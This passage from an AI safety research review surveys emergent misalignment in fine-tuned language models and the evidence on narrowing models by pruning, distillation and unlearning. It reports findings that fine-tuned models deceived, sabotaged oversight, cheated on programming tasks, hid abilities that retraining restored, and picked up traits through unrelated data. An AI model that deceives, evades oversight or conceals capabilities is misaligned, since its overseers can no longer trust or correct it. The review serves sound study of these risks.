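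Stopping training early may be simpler. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code. Among the runs that eventually became misaligned, the last copy without detectable misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because their model was still improving at the task when misalignment appeared. The two findings are compatible, since early stopping can avoid detectable misalignment if developers accept slightly worse performance on the task.

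These models seem to have passed through something like the narrow solution on the way to the broad one, which complicates the idea that the narrow solution is harder to find. But the early copies may already have changed in ways the tests missed. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples. When only 5% were bad, the toxic persona feature became more active, although the measured rate of misalignment was still zero.

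### How reliable the effect is

The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues selected the eight main questions because they produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was only 6% on 48 other questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. Betley and colleagues reply in the *Peer Review File* that they wanted to show that the effect exists, not to measure its exact size, and that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the registered questions much more often.

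Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with a larger set of 240 unfinished sentences. But only two of 12 models with public weights became misaligned in both training runs, and both of those models had more than 200 billion weights. Insecure code seems to be a fairly weak trigger. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment in 27% to 35% of answers to 168 unrelated prompts after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

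Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment on unrelated tasks, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and hostility to humans. They excluded items from the training domain and checked whether the models had simply become less capable. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, which caused almost no misalignment. This is strong evidence that the effect is real. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways, so the overall rate doesn't show how a particular model misbehaves.

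Claims that the effect is easy to reverse need similar care. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in GPT-4o with 35 short steps of training on secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even quicker recovery after about 40 examples of good financial advice, and further training on bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

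### One persona or several tendencies

If fine-tuning gave a model a single malicious character, its descriptions of itself should match its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning six copies of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. They asked each copy whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. They also asked it 350 other questions, ten times each, and counted how many questions received a harmful answer at least once.

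| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |

When shown one of its harmful answers beside an invented alternative, the insecure-code model also picked its own answer as more typical of itself only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers. So asking a specialised model whether it is misaligned would be a poor safety test.

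*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training prompts in the original model's internal activity. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. Models that researchers had only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Rewriting bad advice as code, without changing its content, also cut misalignment by about half. The paper rejects the idea of a general evil persona.

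They also dispute that all misaligned models share one internal direction. Removing a model's own misalignment direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in an insecure-code version of the same model instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

These results rule out the simplest explanation, that any bad data activate the same malicious persona in every context. They are compatible with several overlapping tendencies, which different data strengthen to different degrees. Wang and colleagues' own results suggest this too, since they found ten influential features, several related to sarcasm rather than malice.

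### Ordinary training data

Most companies don't train models on deliberately bad answers, so the effects of harmless data matter more in practice. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. *DataRx* (2026) finds that fine-tuning for an ordinary task can also weaken safety, contrary to an earlier conclusion that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. *DataRx* measures how often harmful prompts succeed, so its finding concerns a loss of refusals, as in the jailbroken model, and not hostility towards someone who asks an innocent question.

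Zhang and colleagues found something closer to emergent misalignment. They trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on a public forum, partly because AI-written text might pass on hidden traits. Even the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, and the lowest-voted ones caused more. Wang and colleagues also saw mild misalignment after brief training on harmless human writing, but the models also became slightly incoherent, so general damage to the models may partly explain the result.

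Fine-tuning on good answers caused almost no misalignment in Domingues and colleagues' controls, so harmless data don't usually have this effect. A developer who fine-tunes a model on legal documents should probably worry more about the model refusing fewer harmful requests than about it praising dictators. Testing only the model's legal work would reveal neither problem.

### Hostile answers and plans

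A model can write that AI should rule the world without planning to bring that about. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed", and in the *Peer Review File* they say they deliberately avoid claiming that the models have misaligned goals. In one of their tests, it made no important difference whether the prompt offered the model points or took them away, which would be odd for a system pursuing an objective.

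Another referee observed that many answers express pleasure in human suffering for its own sake. The usual argument about power-seeking concerns systems that harm people as a means to something else, so these answers don't illustrate it well.

Besides making hostile statements, models trained on insecure code were more willing to deceive. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight, although they showed no misalignment on the standard questions. But none of these experiments tested whether fine-tuning had made a model better at planning or taught it anything new about power. The insecure code contained no information about enslaving people or ruling the world, so the model must have learned those ideas in its earlier training.

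Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of code changed how GPT-4o used what it knew about subjects far from programming. This is a problem for Drexler's claim that specialised training directs a system's broad knowledge to its task, at least when the specialist begins as a general model. If a general model can already plan, narrow training might also change the goals it plans for, though these experiments don't test that. There is no reason to expect the same effect in a network trained from scratch on protein structures, because it hasn't learned about fictional villains whose traits training could strengthen.

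## Whether pruning, distillation and unlearning can make a general model narrow

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of a general model in place, so a developer who wants a narrow model has to deliberately remove some of it. Three methods might produce the compact specialists that Drexler proposed extracting from broad systems. Pruning removes parts of a trained network, distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs, and unlearning is further training meant to remove a particular skill or body of knowledge.

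### How the methods work

To prune a network, researchers first score its parts by how much the wanted task depends on them. Michaud and colleagues, who also ran the parity experiment, remove one part at a time, such as a neuron with its connections, and measure the effect on the loss *L* for the wanted task:

*s* = | average of (*L* with the part − *L* without it) |.

Researchers prune a network by deleting the lowest-scoring parts until it is small enough, then usually train the remainder a little more on the wanted task. Testing every part separately takes too long in a large network, so they estimate each part's score by adding up *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w* over its weights *w*, where *L* is the loss, and taking the absolute value of the total. This is how much the loss would change if those weights went to zero and the loss kept changing at its current rate.

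In distillation, the teacher and the student read the same text, and each gives a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the gap

*D* = Σ *p*ₜ log(*p*ₜ / *p*ₛ),

where *p*ₜ is the teacher's probability for a token, *p*ₛ is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. The gap is zero when the two models agree completely. The student can start from random weights or from the weights of an existing model, and this choice turns out to matter a great deal.

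Unlearning usually needs a "retain set" of examples of what the model should keep and a "forget set" of examples of what it should lose. The simplest method minimises *L*(retain) − *L*(forget), where *L* is the model's loss. This worsens performance on the forget set while protecting it on the retain set. Another method trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on forget-set text. A third, called RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on such text in a random direction.

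A developer can then check whether the model still shows the unwanted skill. If it doesn't, the developer can retrain the model a little to see whether the skill comes back, which would mean it had only been hidden.

Retraining can also mislead, because the examples may teach the model something new. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) recommends that tests give the model as little new information as possible. Another safeguard is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill and compare how fast the two learn.

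### Pruning a general model

Michaud and colleagues first tried pruning on small networks that had learned two groups of parity tasks. Each group had three simple tasks and one that combined them, and they aimed to keep one combined task and remove the other. After pruning, 1,000 steps of training restored performance on the task they wanted to keep. That was too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so part of the original mechanism must have survived.

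Often, though, some of the unwanted task could also be recovered, even after they had pruned as much as they could while preserving the wanted task. The two skills were entangled, meaning they depended on some of the same neurons. The degree of entanglement varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning permanently removed the unwanted task.

A sparsity penalty separated the skills much better. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the wanted task while minimising

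*L* + *λ* Σ ‖*w*‖,

where ‖*w*‖ is the overall size of one neuron's weights, the sum covers all neurons, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron that doesn't help with the wanted task now only adds to the total, so training shrinks it towards zero. After 10,000 steps, the network could lose more neurons without harm, and the unwanted task was not recoverable at any level of pruning.

They then moved to a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and tried to make a smaller model that specializes in predicting Python code. They compared pruning Llama-3.2-1B with training a new network from scratch and with distilling the larger Llama-3.1-8B into a new network. For a given model size and amount of Python data, pruning did substantially better than either, although they call the finding tentative because they didn't fully tune each method. The comparison counts only the data used at this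 stage, not the pretraining data that the pruned model also benefited from.

Once Llama had trained on Python for a while, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the lowest-scoring ones. If Llama had one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else, removing the lowest-scoring parts should have worked better. Either Llama has no such division or the scores don't reflect it.

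Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what their pruned models could still do outside Python, so their smaller model, though good at Python, may still have been a general one. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) measured both general and specific abilities. In its pruned version of Llama3-8B, the average score on general tests fell from 64.1 to 47.5, and the average on tests of the specific abilities fell from 38.4 to 29.8. Those are losses of 26% and 22%, so pruning narrowed the model only slightly, though this may be a good result for a company that wants a cheaper model.

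### Why a fresh student lacks the hidden skill

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) separated what a model does from what it could quickly learn to do. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two models behaved almost identically. They also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to match the same outputs.

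All three models behaved as if they knew no Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The model that started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the one that had never seen Korean. The results were the same for arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

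The likely explanation is that matching new outputs requires only modest changes to a trained network, so most of what supported its Korean can stay in the weights. A newly initialized student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it can't learn Korean if those outputs show no knowledge of it.

Developers rarely have a perfect English-only teacher to copy, so Lee and colleagues made a teacher by applying ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model, then distilled it into a fresh network. The student resisted retraining far better than the teacher did, and sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The method does need a good teacher. In arithmetic, a teacher made with RMU had 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a teacher made with the method that evens out the probabilities. The RMU teacher's student was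 also less resistant to retraining.

Training a fresh student costs a lot of computing. Lee and colleagues offer a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − *α*) *θ* + *αβN*,

where *θ* stands for the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise and *β* scales the noise. At *α* = 0 nothing changes, and at *α* = 1 only noise remains. More damage made the skill harder to recover but took more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering means judging all of it.

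The gains were smaller on a more realistic problem. When Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and hacking from Gemma-2-2B, that knowledge became harder to recover, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resisting recovery and preserving general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled the model on too little text to repair it well, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original pretraining.

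These results suggest a drawback to pruning that Michaud and colleagues' comparison couldn't show. Their pruned model needed less Python data because it started with Llama's weights, but those weights may also retain Llama's other skills in recoverable form. Their distilled student started from scratch, so it trained more slowly but was probably narrower. A developer who wants a truly narrow model may have to accept the slower training.

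### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, seems to threaten this approach, because a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that have nothing to do with them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
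2. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

In the original work, this depended on the teacher and the student having the same starting weights. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change Δ to those weights. Let *J* describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. In a simplified case, where training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

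Δ · *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ = *η*‖*J*Δ‖²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher's change, or at worst sideways. If the student has different starting weights, Δ has no particular relation to them and the guarantee disappears.

A fresh student doesn't share its teacher's starting weights, so Lee and colleagues' results are compatible with the original account of subliminal learning. Later experiments suggest that the requirement for shared starting weights is less strict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared small Pythia models that shared their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, both or neither. For students trained on lists of numbers, the table gives the share that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did, and the typical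 size of the increase among those students.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above the whole comparison group | Median increase among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared starting weights clearly help, but the effect can occur without them. It depended less on them when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, as Lee and colleagues' students did. In that setting, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

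However, much of that transfer wasn't very subliminal, because the student could learn from the raised probability the teacher gave the word "bear", even though the training text never mentioned bears. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained between two Pythia models of different sizes.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The Qwen model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training. Without those instructions, it did so in at most 13.1%, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, though Tang and colleagues did produce it in a Pythia model by training all the weights.

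These experiments transferred preferences, mostly for animals, and a preference takes much less information to convey than a skill such as Korean. Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence that a fresh student would recover a teacher's hidden abilities, but better evidence that it might inherit a tendency. A general model with an unwanted tendency could pass it to a specialist through data about engine repairs, and filtering out mentions of the tendency wouldn't reliably prevent this.

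### Keeping one domain and forgetting the rest

Most unlearning methods need a list of what to forget, which is impractical for a developer who wants to remove nearly everything. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, specify only what to keep. Their method lets the model write text of its own and trains it to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens in that text, while also training it on the domain it should keep. The combined loss is

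*λ* × average of log *p*(*x*) over the model's own text + (1 − *λ*) × *L*(retain),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a text *x*, and *λ* balances forgetting against keeping. They use the model's own text because it samples what the model knows, and it erased more than passages from Wikipedia did.

They applied this to several models, keeping medicine in some and mathematics in others. The medical version of OLMo-2-7B scored 47.5% on medical multiple-choice tests, compared with 50.6% before. Prompts designed to trick it into harmful answers succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, down from as much as 29.2%. Part of this success comes from an added check that returns a fixed refusal whenever the model's probabilities are close to even. Its other abilities fell unevenly:

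| Test | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 71.3% | 0.4% | about 0% |
| General knowledge | 44.2% | 23.1% | 25% |
| Easier science questions | 76.3% | 47.9% | 25% |
| Everyday physics | 77.3% | 64.2% | 50% |
| Choosing a sensible ending | 59.6% | 35.4% | 25% |

The model lost all of its maths ability but kept a fair amount of science. Sasaki and colleagues found that the general questions it could still answer were often close to medicine, such as those about biology or health. So this method doesn't isolate a domain precisely, and which other abilities remain depends partly on what the model represents as similar to that domain.

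After the unlearning, fine-tuning the model on only 400 examples from an ordinary instruction dataset raised the share of harmful prompts that succeeded to about 40%. Because the dataset was a general one, the examples probably reactivated old abilities rather than teaching harmful ones. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that their method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and they recommend it only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards.

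Some developers may be content to suppress abilities rather than remove them. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, trained models to refuse requests outside their purpose, such as a request that a coding assistant write a poem. *No More, No Less* (2026) proposes limiting the computations a model can use for each request, without changing its weights. If such a limit works, the system lacks the blocked abilities while the limit is on. That may be enough when one company controls the model, but the limit offers little protection once someone else has the weights. Even a careful company may accidentally bring back a suppressed skill when it updates the model with new data.

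### Removing one skill from a public model

Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so suppressing a capability in such a model isn't enough. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, looked for a method that removes a chosen capability, withstands attempts to restore it, and leaves related skills intact. They tested methods on models with up to 8 billion weights, using harmless capabilities, such as knowing geography facts and writing Perl programs, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. None of the methods met all three requirements.

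Models that refused to state a fact could often still recognise it. Two versions of Qwen3-8B refused all 159 questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" When asked instead whether each of several cities was the capital, they picked the right one 90.8% of the time if it was on the list, compared with 96.2% for the original model. This is less useful to an attacker than it sounds, because a much weaker model had written the lists, and its own most frequent suggestion was right about as often. But it does show that a model can refuse to state a fact it still knows. A specialist trained not to discuss its off switch might likewise still recognise a true statement about it, and could perhaps use that knowledge in a plan.

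Perl was difficult in another way, because the model lost it abruptly. When Proud and Fram edited all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B with RMU, the share of Perl problems it solved declined slowly and then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop training before other skills suffer. In three of five later attempts to stop at the right moment, the training damaged the model's ability in another language, Bash, first.

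Editing a single layer did less damage to the model's other abilities. In all five runs, it removed at least half of the model's Perl ability with little harm to Python or Bash. But in all five, training on eight examples restored at least half of what the model had lost.

The number format in which a developer saves a model can distort these tests. Many developers train with 32-bit numbers and release the model with 16-bit ones, and the conversion can round away any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. After retraining on eight Perl examples at the lowest learning rate, 82% of the recovered skill disappeared in the 16-bit version. At learning rates at least ten times higher, almost all of the recovered skill remained wherever the retraining had worked. Rounding is therefore no defence against retraining, but because it can change the results, developers have to test the exact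 version they release.

Proud and Fram also tried four methods that locate the weights or features behind a fact or concept and then edit only those. None was clearly better than untargeted editing. Proud and Fram have not yet tested a fresh student like the one Lee and colleagues trained, though they plan to try distilling harmless behaviour from a filtered teacher. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence against quick edits to a finished model than against rebuilding one.

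### Many circuits or one algorithm

How far these methods can go may depend on whether general ability consists of many separate circuits (sets of parts that each carry out one kind of task) or a single algorithm. Michaud and colleagues left this question open.

The best evidence for separate circuits is in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), by Han, Andreas and colleagues. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. They paired each problem with a slightly altered one that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. They estimated which neurons did most to change the answer, then set the top 0.1% to their activity on the other problem in the pair. This cut accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9 points on average, but by only 2.5 points on tasks in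 other domains.

Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The older model GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Only language neurons appeared in large numbers in the early layers, which suggests that the reasoning circuits all work on text that shared language circuits have already processed. A model specialized in physics would then need the language circuits as well as the physics ones.

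How specific a model's parts are to one task depends on the size of the parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in smaller models. Different tasks relied on mostly the same large components, such as whole blocks of neurons. By one of their two methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Individual neurons were much more specific to a task, but the neurons that mattered varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons important for one example were also important for at least half of the others.

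That combination may help explain why narrowing a finished model is so hard. Removing large components damages everything, while removing the neurons that a task uses most consistently leaves many others that contribute to it occasionally. A little retraining could rebuild the skill from those. This would also explain why random pruning did as well as careful pruning on Python, since both would leave enough of these neurons for retraining to use. This remains a guess, because neither study of circuits tested whether a skill returned after retraining.

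Reasoning and factual knowledge seem partly separable. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed components of a model's weights that are associated with memorised text. The model got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but it could still reason logically and answer questions from a supplied passage.

Cruder unlearning methods damage a model's reasoning as well as the knowledge they target. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), one method reduced a reasoning model's accuracy to zero on every maths test. Maccoby and Wang report in *REDaCT* (2026) that existing methods can leave such models unable to reason coherently or finish an answer. Their own method avoids this by steering the model away from the unwanted facts while it answers, which suppresses the facts rather than removing them.

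### Removing planning itself

All these methods target knowledge or skills in a subject. A developer worried about power-seeking might find it more useful to keep those and remove the model's ability to plan. Planning wasn't one of the four domains Han and colleagues studied, so their results don't show whether it has its own circuits.

The closest experiments interfere with planning only while the model is running. To write "an accountant", a model must choose "an" before it writes the noun. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) identifies features that represent the coming noun and finds that switching them off or strengthening them affects whether the model writes "a" or "an". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studies rhyming in Gemma-3-27B, which selects a rhyme at the line break, before writing the next line. Replacing the output of five attention heads at that point made the model follow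 a different rhyme 57% of the time, which was 90% of the effect of replacing all the activity there.

So at least one simple kind of planning depends on a few identifiable parts of the model. But anticipating a word is very different from comparing courses of action by their consequences. Both experiments also left the model's weights unchanged, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried to remove planning permanently from a general model.

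Choosing the forget set would be hard. Korean text is easy to tell from English text, but a written plan isn't necessarily a product of planning, as Carlsmith's business plan example shows. A model trained to do badly on a collection of plans might stop writing them but still plan when it acts. Targeting the internal mechanism would be better, but researchers would have to find it first, as they did with the path channels of the Sokoban network.

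Dangerous work in biology or hacking takes many steps. Proud and Fram intend to test whether breaking the links between those steps harms legitimate uses less than erasing the individual facts. This more limited approach might stop a model from completing one kind of dangerous project while leaving it able to plan others.
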